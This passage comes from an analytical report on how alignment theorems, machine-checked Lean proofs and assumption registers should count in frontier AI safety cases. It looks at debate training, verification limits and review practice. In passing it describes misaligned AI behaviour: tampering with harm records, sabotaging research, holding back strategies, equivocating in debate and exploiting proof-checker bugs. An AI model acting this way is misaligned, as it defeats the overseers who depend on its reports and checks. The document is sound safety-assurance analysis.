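The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's chance of harm. Here it picks C, assumes a 90 per cent chance of harm and blocks the action, although C is probably false. The theorem states that, with enough data, the chance of harm the guardrail uses will be at least as high as the true one. The proof is short:

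1. The chosen theory has the highest product, so its product is at least as high as the true theory's.
2. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one on the list.
3. The chosen theory is then no more probable than the true theory, so it can have the higher product only if its chance of harm is at least as high.

The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, and Bengio and colleagues say they do not deal with the rate of convergence. Suppose C is true, but the early data is misleading and C's probability falls to 0.01. Its product is now 0.009, so the guardrail picks B and uses a 10 per cent chance of harm when the real chance is 90 per cent. The theorem implies that such mistakes will eventually stop, but some could be fatal before then.

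The true theory must also be on the list with a probability above zero. Otherwise, the guardrail may settle on the theory that fits the data best, which could predict everyday events very well and still be wrong about a rare poison. This version of the theorem also assumes that each observation is independent of the others, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues analyse dependent data separately.

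The paper states most of this openly, so citing it as proof that an AI is safe would mean ignoring its own text. Its title is a question, and its introduction says that the bounds "are not hard bounds but only hold with some probability". It presents the work as a step towards a guardrail and lists remaining problems, such as how to represent harm. It also describes how an agent might tamper with the record so that harm appeared not to have happened.

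### Theorems cited for pessimism

Theorems can also lend too much support to the view that nobody can make AI safe. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims in the abstract that AI alignment rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction", and offers five "pillars of impossibility" as confirmation:

| Yao's claim | Argument for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policies have measure zero, so a random search would never find one | A small change to a safe network can make it unsafe | This isn't true of every safe network |
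| Checking that a policy is safe is intractable | It is as hard as a standard problem in logic | This concerns the hardest cases, and a developer could build a system that is easier to check |
| A model can't get enough data on rare disasters | Real examples of a one-in-a-million event take millions of samples to collect | Models can also learn from simulations, written descriptions and general rules |
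| Safety rules contain more information than a network can store | The rules are numerous and arbitrary | The proof sketch estimates neither the size of the rules nor the capacity of the network |
| Training for capability makes a model less safe | Learning broad patterns blurs the exceptions that safety depends on | This is a claim about what usually happens in training, which needs experiments |

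The measure-zero claim is wrong as stated, though it sounds the most mathematical. If a network refuses every request by a wide margin and its inputs are limited in size, slightly different parameters would produce the same refusals, so safe networks of this useless kind take up some volume in parameter space. Yao also infers in the proof sketch that a set has measure zero because it has no interior. The irrational numbers between 0 and 1 are a counterexample because they contain no interval but have a total length of 1.

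Yao's experiment doesn't fit the claim either. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) met the safety threshold. Yao takes this as support for the theorem. The result suggests that safe policies were rare in that experiment, but a random search still found some.

All five pillars also depend on Yao's assumption that a system is safe only if no possible input would lead it to cause a catastrophe. Safety cases normally aim for an acceptably small risk instead. A reasonable argument for the stricter standard is that a capable misaligned AI might search for the rare input that causes a disaster. But failing to meet that standard would not show that the risk was unacceptable. Yao writes later in the paper that the barriers are "not a declaration of impossibility", which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

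The result on checking policies is standard, and it conflicts with one of Nayebi's more hopeful claims, that a verifier can efficiently decide whether an agent has exactly zero chance of misbehaving within a limited number of steps. Suppose the agent's environment picks one input at random from a vast number. The chance of misbehaviour is zero only if the agent is safe on every input, and checking this is the problem that Yao describes. As stated, Nayebi's claim implies that a fast method exists for a problem that most complexity theorists believe has none.

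Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, reaches a narrower conclusion. Agarwal considers procedures that examine an AI system and declare it aligned or unaligned, and would like one to have three properties:

- Soundness: it never approves a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned one.
- Tractability: it finishes in a reasonable time, even for large systems.

Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these but not all three. For a safety case, this is less discouraging than the title suggests, because a developer needs a certificate for one system, not a procedure that gives the right verdict on every possible system. A sound and fast procedure that rejected many aligned systems would be good enough if the developer could build a useful system that passed.

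One of the two theorems behind this result also has a gap. In Agarwal's running example, a system outputs 1 for any number above a threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Agarwal argues that a verifier cannot distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06 if it never tries an input between them. But Agarwal defines the verifier as receiving the system itself, so it could read the threshold. The argument applies to someone who can only submit inputs, such as an outside researcher testing a commercial model. The three-way conflict still holds because it also follows from the other theorem, which concerns how hard it is to verify neural networks.

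Agarwal also reports an experiment with a tiny network that was supposed to output at least 0.5 across a region. A fast, sound verifier certified at most 49 per cent of the region, which Agarwal treats as confirmation of the theory. But the network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 in places, in which case no sound verifier could have certified the whole region.

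Agarwal writes in the abstract that alignment is "undecidable for Turing-complete architectures", meaning systems that can carry out any computation. In the paper, Agarwal explains that today's deployed language models are not Turing-complete in the strict sense, because their context windows and numerical precision are limited. For these models, the result is only that verification can take extremely long in the worst case. Someone who read only the abstract could easily think that nobody can ever verify anything about them.

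Pessimists, like optimists, can read too much into a theorem. A proof that no method works for every system is weak evidence about a particular system, just as a proof about an idealised agent is weak evidence about a trained model.

### Would frontier safety cases catch the mistake?

If a developer cited an overstated theorem in a safety case, the structure of the case should expose the problem, because the theorem's assumptions would need their own evidence. But Feakins and colleagues at the University of York doubt that frontier AI safety cases are rigorous enough yet. They observe that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that AI researchers have borrowed the term without many of the methods behind it.

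One published safety case template rests the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Without that argument, a developer could put a theorem directly under the claim "the model is honest", and nothing in the document would prompt a reviewer to ask whether the theorem applied.

Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases written only for release, and they support this objection by comparing AI with aircraft engines. They argue that engines are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Tests, such as firing birds at an engine, are only one part of the case. They warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", the term Haddon-Cave used for the military regime behind the Nimrod.

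They go further and suggest that if AI researchers don't adopt the established methods, there is no reason to use safety cases at all. That seems too strong. A clear argument with its evidence attached could help a reviewer even if its writers had never studied safety engineering. But developers who don't use the established methods couldn't cite the record of safety cases in other industries as a reason to trust their own.

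Ryan Greenblatt (2025) argues for giving safety cases a smaller role in *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*. He doesn't expect companies to produce serious ones for the risks that worry him most. He thinks that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe would have "bad epistemic effects", much as Leveson argued about safety engineers. The effects would be worse because a company that failed to make a good case would very likely carry on anyway, and would want the document to make it look good.

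He proposes that companies publish risk reports that collect the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and the views of employees. Such a report could present an alignment theorem next to an experiment that cast doubt on its assumptions. People writing a safety case would have less reason to look for that experiment.

Greenblatt also considers the best argument against his proposal. Evidence about AI risk will probably be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. Sparse evidence counts against developers who have to prove safety, but it may look like permission to go ahead if they only have to report risks. He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but expects that insisting on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones. As a compromise, he suggests that a risk report could include a safety case and criticism of it. This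 seems sensible for theorems, since it keeps the demand for a positive argument and lets critics challenge the assumptions.

Anthropic has begun to publish risk reports. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first report is 104 pages long and covers catastrophic risks, including sabotage, one at a time. The commentary suggests adding a section on the risks Anthropic did not consider and why.

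### What release decisions rest on

Developers appear to rely mainly on tests. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers were validating frontier models mainly through independent testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. AISI noted that year that most frontier developers were not using approaches based on formal proofs.

Agarwal examined four well-known safety claims from 2022 and 2023, and none depended on a theorem. One was OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, which was based on internal test prompts. The others concerned Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, and were based on benchmarks, comparisons or scores from training. Agarwal classifies all current methods of evaluating alignment as statistical evidence from a limited number of inputs.

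None of these works reports a developer or regulator basing a decision about a frontier model on an alignment theorem. This fits with the *Singapore Consensus*, which had contributors from the leading companies and stated that formal methods could not yet provide strong assurance about frontier systems. The evidence is indirect, however, and a few cases could have gone unnoticed, because none of these works checks whether the companies' system cards and risk reports from 2025 and 2026 cite a theorem.

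They also do not consider how regulators would treat a theorem under the recent frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, or under the EU's code of practice. If a developer told a regulator that its model was provably corrigible, it is unclear whether anyone would have to ask what the proof assumed.

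## Does checking proofs by machine remove the problem?

A developer that called its model provably corrigible could add that a computer had checked the proof. The check would settle most doubts about the proof's reasoning, but not doubts about what the theorem means or whether it applies to the model.

### What a proof checker establishes

In Lean, the language of the SP1 proofs, a mathematician writes definitions, a statement and a proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and a few axioms by the rules of Lean's logic.

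The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists what else a valid claim needs. Other people must be able to compile the whole project, and the proof must use nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Lean lets users add their own axioms, including false ones, or skip a proof by writing "sorry", but a single command reveals both by listing the axioms behind any theorem. The theorem must also be the one the author claims to have proved, and no command checks that. Someone could prove a complicated statement named "TheRiemannHypothesis" that is unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis.

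Suppose a developer wants to prove that every well-trained research assistant reports all its failed experiments to its user. The kernel could accept a proof of any of these versions:

- The file defines a well-trained assistant as one that outscores every assistant of its design. The author meant every *other* assistant. No assistant outscores itself, so none is well-trained and the theorem is empty. The same reasoning would prove that every well-trained assistant hides its failures.
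- The definition of "reports" leaves out the condition that the user can see the report, so an entry in a hidden log counts.
- The conclusion is only that the assistant reports at least one of its failures.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately did something similar with Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In effect, he replaced "the sum equals the target" with "the sum minus the target is zero". Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The definition therefore counts the primes 3 and 3 as summing to 20, and to every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels that checked the file accepted it. Testing the definition on 20 would have revealed the mistake.

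An error that makes a formal statement too strong tends to be noticed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem stated without excluding zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so an author who kept failing to prove it would eventually look at the statement again. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the intended one, and a successful proof doesn't reveal the error.

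For some theorems, a successful proof is good evidence that the statement is right. An AI system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, which states that every group of a certain kind is on a particular list. According to Xena, the proof is by far the best evidence that the Lean statement is correct, presumably because a wrong entry in the list would probably make the statement false. A proof of an alignment theorem is weaker evidence, because a mistake that makes the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, as happened with SP1, makes the theorem easier to prove.

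### Could the checker be wrong?

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that his team pushed a fix an hour after the bug report. The false proof had also passed an older version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug. Two checkers would be very unlikely to fail together if their failures were random, but this proof relied on a bug in each. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

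Lean now comes with four extra checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency, assuming that a version of set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Anthropic's Claude models wrote the checker and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

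For most purposes, very little doubt about the deduction now remains. That doubt would matter more if an AI system that might be misaligned had written the proof of its own safety.

### When correct proofs become cheap

Avra Cohn needed six months for one machine-checked proof about the VIPER chip. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers with results on open problems. Its models had spent an average of three hours on each result. About 290 of the papers came with Lean code. Three papers, none of which came with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Anthropic has produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mathematicians used con-leche to help check it.

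It is easy to overestimate how much this helps a safety case. Suppose reviewers see three ways in which an alignment theorem could let them down:

1. They think there is a 5 per cent chance that the proof contains an error.
2. They think there is a 10 per cent chance that the formal statement doesn't mean what people take it to mean.
3. They think there is a 20 per cent chance that some assumption is false for the system in question.

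If these doubts are independent, the chance that nothing is wrong is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68 per cent. A perfect proof checker removes only the first doubt, which raises the figure to 72 per cent.

When a proof took a specialist a year, a reviewer could infer that somebody had thought hard about the problem. Proofs that take little effort may also weaken that inference. A developer could now ask a model for a theorem that concludes "the system is honest" and let the model look for assumptions that make the proof work. The theorem would be correct, but perhaps nobody would have considered whether the assumptions resemble a real training run. This is speculation about developers, but theoretical computer scientists already face a similar problem.

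The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone studies it. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list has 1,665.

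The new rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Each submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining the work. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose any substantial use. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

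The committee asked for videos rather than Lean proofs because it worried mainly about authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results, not about papers being wrong. A regulator might have the same trouble with a developer who can't say what would happen if human judges were slightly worse than a theorem assumes. The committee calls the rules experiments, and authors won't hear its decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the videos work.

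DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, are much more hostile. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it, and that formal verification of programs bypasses this process. DeMillo and Lipton now call the OpenAI release "industrial pollution" and expect the supply of human attention to run out. This seems too strong as an attack on proof checking, since CompCert and seL4 have earned a good deal of trust even though probably very few of their users have read the proofs. But the point about attention applies to alignment theorems, because someone has to understand the assumptions to decide whether they fit a real system.

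The mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes a milder version of the problem in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but admits that this is "basically an appeal to authority". An official who accepts a checked alignment theorem would be in much the same position, except that Friedman could study the proof if he wanted to.

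### How often do automatic translations keep the meaning?

Few safety engineers write Lean, so they would probably ask a model to translate their theorem into it. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested such translations in *Beyond Compilation*, using 227 statements from four university textbooks. They recorded whether each translation compiled, meaning Lean accepted it as well-formed, and whether AI judges rated it faithful to the original.

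| System | Compiled | Compiled and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single attempt | 24% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with compiler feedback | 89% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and a drafting tool | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, single attempt | 94% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, single attempt | 96% | 83% |

Compiler feedback lets a model see Lean's error messages and keep editing. It nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, from 45 to 127, but also raised the number that compiled but failed the faithfulness test from 9 to 76, since a model can remove an error message by changing what the statement means. In one translation, a demanding condition about loops became one that is always true. Among runs with feedback, 83 per cent of those that took one or two steps ended in a faithful statement, compared with 12 per cent of those that took 19 or more. Harder statements presumably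 also take more steps, so the editing may not explain the whole drop.

The AI judges made mistakes too, so three people reviewed every rejected translation from the version of GPT-5.2 with all three tools. They confirmed 54 errors among the 198 translations that compiled, or 27 per cent.

The newer models did far better. A further review, mostly by AI, found only four real errors among the 54 rejected translations from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. That would put the models' error rates at about 0.5 and 1.4 per cent, respectively, of the translations that compiled. The true rates could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations.

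Zhang and colleagues had people review a random sample of outputs from Aristotle, a theorem-proving system made by the company Harmonic, and the majority judged 47 of 59 faithful. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) gives a lower figure. On 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook, Aristotle produced a complete proof 97.6 per cent of the time but stated the right theorem only 67.3 per cent of the time. This figure deserves less weight because the post advertises a competing tool. One problem was to show that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number in exactly one way, but Aristotle proved only that they can balance it.

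Alignment claims are probably harder to translate into formal language than textbook mathematical statements. "Compact" and "continuous" have standard definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and human experts check those definitions carefully. Someone formalising "honest" would have to choose a definition, and a reviewer could reasonably dispute it.

Machine checking can also hide a mistake by correcting it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out an operation on a matrix, and the software corrected it because the Lean version wouldn't otherwise compile. The rate for incorrect steps matters more for safety cases, since the purpose of a review is to find mistakes. If software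 silently repaired a flawed argument in a safety case, the argument could pass the check while the document people read still contained the flaw.

Even when the code has no translation error, readers can assume that it covers more than it does. Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean file proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered these theorems, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that it did.

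In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. If they are right, the theorem can still be true, but the machine check gives no assurance about the argument people read. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the impossibility results about alignment, this concerns the general case, so translation could still go well most of the time.

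### What machine checking adds

An author who works in Lean must state every assumption, which is an advantage for a safety case. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve their own code, shows how to use this. Its Lean version states any statistical claim that a result depends on as an explicit assumption. It also includes "non-vacuity witnesses", examples that satisfy a theorem's assumptions and so show that the theorem applies to something. Anyone who tried to supply a witness for the theorem about well-trained assistants would have found that none exists.

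It is also easy to test whether a theorem needs an assumption by deleting the assumption and trying the proof again. In several chapters of a textbook by Terence Tao, Harmonic's system found four exercises that were false as written and two with an assumption that the proof didn't need (*Aristotle* (2025)). A developer who finds an unnecessary assumption in a safety case no longer has to support it with evidence.

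Rechecking is fast. According to de Moura, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. With a Lean version of the debate theorem, a researcher who changed the definition of stability could quickly see which later steps no longer worked.

Software can also reduce how much people have to read. The tool in *Lean Atlas* (2026) starts from a theorem and picks out the definitions that can affect its meaning, ignoring those that matter only to the proof. The Lean statement of the group classification draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but only about 5,600 contain definitions that matter to the statement. Even so, the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the hardest definitions.

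### Alignment theorems in Lean

Some researchers have already used Lean for claims about alignment. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result in decision theory. The theorem states that an agent whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions will act as if it were maximising the average value of some quantity, called utility. The paper calls its proof "a rigorous foundation for AI alignment" and says that machine checking provides much stronger guarantees than informal reasoning.

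Machine checking gives a stronger guarantee that the theorem follows from its conditions. But an agent that wanted to cause as much suffering as possible could meet those conditions too, so the theorem is no evidence that an AI system has good aims. The paper also defines a safety constraint that puts an upper limit on catastrophic outcomes, but somebody would still have to show that a particular system satisfies it.

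*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which deals with formal rules for AI agents that do security work, is much more careful. Lean checks the deductions from the rules. The paper separately lists the assumptions needed to apply those deductions to a real agent, and it states that Lean has not validated claims about deployment, such as whether the monitoring hooks in the operating system are complete.

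## Which safeguards keep a theorem's credit in line with its assumptions?

A list of assumptions, like the one in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, lets readers see what a theorem leaves unproven. Someone still has to look for evidence on each assumption, notice if it stops being true, and update the safety claim. An assumption register is a table that assigns this work. No frontier AI developer is known to keep one for an alignment theorem, so the version here is a proposal. However, engineers in aviation, defence and nuclear power have used most of its parts for years.

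### What goes in the register

Each row covers one thing that the argument needs and the theorem does not prove. It has eight fields:

- The assumption, in plain words and in symbols. The words let an engineer judge whether it is realistic, and the symbols settle what it means. "Small errors in the subclaims" could describe both the mistaken and the corrected definition of stability in the debate theorem.
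- The step that uses it. If no step of the proof does, the assumption is either unnecessary or needed somewhere else in the safety case.
- Its kind. More proof can settle a mathematical assumption and measurement can settle an empirical one, while an organisational assumption depends on what people at the company do.
- The evidence so far, which may be "none".
- The observation that would refute it. If nobody can think of one, reviewers should know that the assumption is untestable.
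- The owner, a named person who can commission tests and delay a release.
- The review date, or an event that triggers a review.
- The claim that falls if the assumption fails.

### Six rows for the debate safety case

The AI company imagined by Buhl and colleagues wants to use a somewhat superhuman research agent, trained by debate, in an offline data centre. Suppose it wants the theorem to guarantee correct answers more than 95 per cent of the time. In the corrected version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that accuracy in equilibrium is above 1 − 5ε, so the company needs ε to be 0.01. Suppose also that debates are three levels deep (d = 3) and that the stability constant ρ is 4, which is its value in the paper's example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Several of the theorem's conditions then depend on the same small number:

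ε / ρ^(d+1) = 0.01 / 4⁴ ≈ 0.00004, or one in 25,600

The first half of the register might look like this:

| Assumption | In symbols | Where the argument uses it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium reached: neither debater could gain noticeably from another strategy | u(s′) ≤ u(s) + α for every strategy s′, with α < 0.00004 | The theorem that turns equilibrium into accuracy | Empirical |
| Exploration: the models have not held back better strategies | The same inequality, for every strategy the model could play but has not tried | No step of the proof; it supports the equilibrium row | Empirical |
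| Stability: small errors about subclaims rarely change the conclusion | If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ | The proof that honesty pays | Mathematical for a given argument, empirical for a range of questions |
| Independent evidence: pieces of evidence do not share errors | P(all wrong) = the product of the separate probabilities | No step of the corrected proof; needed if the company uses majority votes to stabilise arguments | Empirical |
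| Human judgement: judges are usually right | P(verdict ≠ truth) ≤ h | No step of the proof; needed to read "correct" as "true" | Empirical |
| Low stakes: a few errors can do only a little damage | H × k is much smaller than V | No step of the proof; needed to get from few errors to acceptable risk | Empirical and organisational |

In the first two rows, u(s) is the average reward from strategy s. In the last row, H is the most harm one decision can do, k is the number of decisions before the next round of training, and V is everything at stake.

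Four of the six assumptions do not appear in any step of the proof. A Lean version of the theorem would therefore not list them, and someone who audited only the mathematics would not find them. The assumption about human judgement is easy to miss because the theorem defines a correct answer as what human judges would say.

In the second half, the owners and review points are invented:

| Assumption | Evidence so far | What would refute it | Owner and review | What falls |
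|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium reached | One attempt with a tiny model, which failed | A debater's average reward rises by more than α after further training | Head of training; every run | The limit on the error rate |
| Exploration | None, and no known method | Alice's reward drops when the company freezes her and trains Bob further | Red team; every run | The equilibrium row |
| Stability | None for research questions | Small changes in Bob's probabilities often reverse conclusions | Theory lead; when the questions change | The incentive to be honest |
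| Independent evidence | None | Errors cluster on the same questions in trials with known answers | Data lead; when sources change | Any argument that relies on majority votes |
| Human judgement | Mixed results from debate experiments | Judges make the same mistakes repeatedly in trials with known answers | Head of human studies; every quarter | The claim that answers are true |
| Low stakes | A sketch of the argument | Testers sabotage a paper with fewer bad actions than the case assumes | Security lead; after each upgrade | The claim of acceptable risk |

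Filling in the refutation column also shows how much work some of the evidence would take. With these numbers, at most one in 25,600 questions can lack a stable argument. To be 95 per cent confident of that from a random sample, people would have to check about 77,000 questions and find no unstable arguments. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about seven years. For the equilibrium row, suppose Alice's reward typically varies by 0.1 from one debate to the next. The company would need more than six million debates to measure the average with a standard error of 0.00004. That might be feasible with simulated judges, but not with human ones. The theorem's conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so training could work without meeting them, but the company could not then cite the theorem as the reason.

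The register should record a value for ρ, because stability in the corrected theorem is a matter of degree. An argument that holds only if all ten of its subclaims are true has a ρ of 10, which lowers the permitted share of exceptions from one in 25,600 to one in a million.

A full register would need more rows for the theorem's other assumptions, such as that an honest Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and that the two debaters have similar abilities.

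### How the top claim changes

Without a register, the company might have written:

> Debate training provably makes the research agent honest, so it will not sabotage our research.

With the register in front of them, its staff could defend something like this:

> If training has reached an equilibrium, and nearly all the agent's questions have stable arguments that it can support, then more than 95 per cent of the time it gives the answer our judging process would endorse. We do not have good evidence that these conditions hold, so we do not rely on this result. Our case for running the agent offline for 12 hours at a time rests on the limits of the data centre, the reset after each run, and tests of the papers it produces.

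The second version covers one use of the agent and doesn't mention honesty. The company can also use it to decide what to work on. If an experiment later supported stability for a certain type of question, the company could remove that condition for those questions and keep the other conditions.

Some evidence suggests that assumption registers help. Users could see in advance from seL4's public list of assumptions that its proof did not cover faulty hardware, and an audit of the assumptions in SP1's proofs found an empty theorem. But these are individual cases, and no known study compares projects that keep a register with projects that don't. Nearly all the work of keeping a register is in gathering the evidence for its entries.

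An assumption register is most likely to fail because people fill it in by rote. Every evidence field might read "expert judgement", or one manager might own all the rows and renew them each quarter without looking. A reviewer could ask when a row last caused somebody to weaken a claim. If the answer is never, either the assumptions are unusually good or nobody is checking them. A register also can't include assumptions that nobody has noticed.

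### Rules for wording claims

A company could protect its careful wording with a few rules for anyone who summarises the safety case:

- Use "proved" only with the property proved and the mathematical model it is about.
- Keep any condition that lacks evidence in the same paragraph as the claim, including in the executive summary.
- Where a theorem defines a word such as "honest" in a special way, use the definition instead of the word.
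- Say whether a bound is an average or a worst case.

These rules are proposals, and no AI developer is known to have adopted rules like these. Avra Cohn asked for something similar in 1989 after her work on VIPER, and Gunton did so after examining SP1.

The best evidence that a source's wording affects later reports comes from health news. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared British university press releases with the papers they described and the newspaper stories that followed. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81 per cent of the stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when the press release did not. The study was observational, so the press releases may not explain the whole difference, but it suggests that journalists often repeat the wording they receive. Officials who read summaries of safety cases may do the same.

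Wording rules have few drawbacks beyond some awkward sentences. They will fail if the conditions turn into boilerplate. For example, "subject to standard assumptions" would comply with most style guides without identifying any of the assumptions.

### What other industries require

The closest precedent for justifying a theorem's assumptions is in aviation. DO-333, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, explains how developers can use formal methods when they certify aircraft software under the main standard, DO-178C. Developers have to show that the method is sound, meaning that it never classifies a property as true when it might be false. They also have to describe and justify every assumption in the analysis, such as those about the target computer or the range of the data. If a proof shows that a program never divides by zero as long as its airspeed input stays between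 30 and 500 knots, the developer must explain what keeps the input in that range. Developers must still run some tests on the target computer.

Airbus had used proofs in place of some tests of A380 software before DO-333 appeared, so the approach is practical for real aircraft. The contribution of the rule about assumptions is harder to tell, since certified software goes through many other checks. The main cost is staff who understand both the proof and the aircraft. An equivalent rule for alignment theorems could fail because engineers can bench-test most of the assumptions in aircraft software, while nobody yet knows how to test whether a model has held back strategies. Developers under pressure might then accept a weak justification just to complete the form.

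Safety engineers also have standard ways to show assumptions in a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, claims go in rectangles, evidence goes in circles, and assumptions go in ovals marked "A". The GSN standard defines an assumption as a statement that the writer intentionally leaves unsupported. This is reasonable for a background fact, such as a plant having staff on site at night. But if a theorem's assumption, such as "training has reached an equilibrium", goes in an oval, the diagram can be complete without any evidence for it. Writers should put a theorem's assumptions in rectangles, where missing evidence shows up as a gap.

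In 2011 Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly and two colleagues proposed marking the links in a GSN diagram with assurance claim points. Each point leads to a separate argument for trusting that link, which may connect a claim to the claims below it, to its evidence or to its context. For the debate theorem, the company would use one point to justify trusting the proof, and a machine check would be a good justification. It would use another to justify inferring a claim about this agent from a claim about equilibria, and at present it would have very little to say. The GSN standard now includes assurance claim points, but the published support for them consists mostly of worked examples. They also create a second set of arguments to write and maintain, which busy reviewers may skip.

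### Defeaters

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues attaches defeaters to its claims, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its support might fail. One defeater is that a debater could defend a false conclusion by using the same term in different senses in different subclaims. Each subclaim would be true in the sense used there, so a judge who saw only one of them would have no reason to object. Some debate protocols penalize this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not.

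A register and a list of defeaters overlap, but the register starts from the argument's stated assumptions, so it might not include "debaters use words consistently". Someone looking for ways to cheat at debate would be more likely to think of that assumption.

Eliminative argumentation, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 2010s, builds the whole case from defeaters, or reasons for doubt. The writer lists them and looks for evidence that eliminates each one. Confidence is the number eliminated out of the number identified, such as five out of eight. This keeps the remaining doubts in view, but a team that never thought of the other three defeaters would get a higher score, five out of five.

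Engineers have applied the method to large systems, including the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beams. Most accounts of this work come from people who used the method, and they don't show whether it prevents accidents. For frontier AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the developer look for defeaters. This would help catch defeaters the developer missed, as long as the outsiders don't all think like the developer's staff.

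### Who should review a theorem?

Reviewing a theorem in a safety case involves checking its proof, its formalisation and its fit to the system. Mathematicians can check the proof, with help from software such as Lean. To check the formalisation, a reviewer must be able to compare its definitions with the words in the safety case and ask, for example, whether "correct" means "true". To check the fit, reviewers need to look at training records, trials with human judges, and how the company runs the system in practice.

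Few people could do all of this well. Three complexity theorists corrected the debate theorem's definition of stability, but they could not have learned from that work whether a training run had converged. An evaluator with access to the run might not know why the difference between marginal and conditional probabilities matters.

A rough calculation shows the benefit of choosing reviewers from different specialties. Suppose each reviewer catches 70 per cent of problems in their own area and 10 per cent elsewhere, reviewers miss things independently, and a problem is equally likely to be in the proof, the formalisation or the fit. Three mathematicians would catch 97 per cent of problems in the proof but only 27 per cent of the rest, which is about half of all problems. One specialist in each area would catch about 76 per cent. The real advantage could be larger, because in most of the cases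 involving chips, cryptography and software, the main problem was outside the steps of the proof.

When specialists split the work, each may assume that another has covered a difficult question that falls between their areas. The register can reduce this risk if each row records who checked it and what they looked at.

Three existing kinds of review cover parts of this work:

| | Independent safety assessor | Peer reviewer | Embedded evaluator |
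|---|---|---|---|
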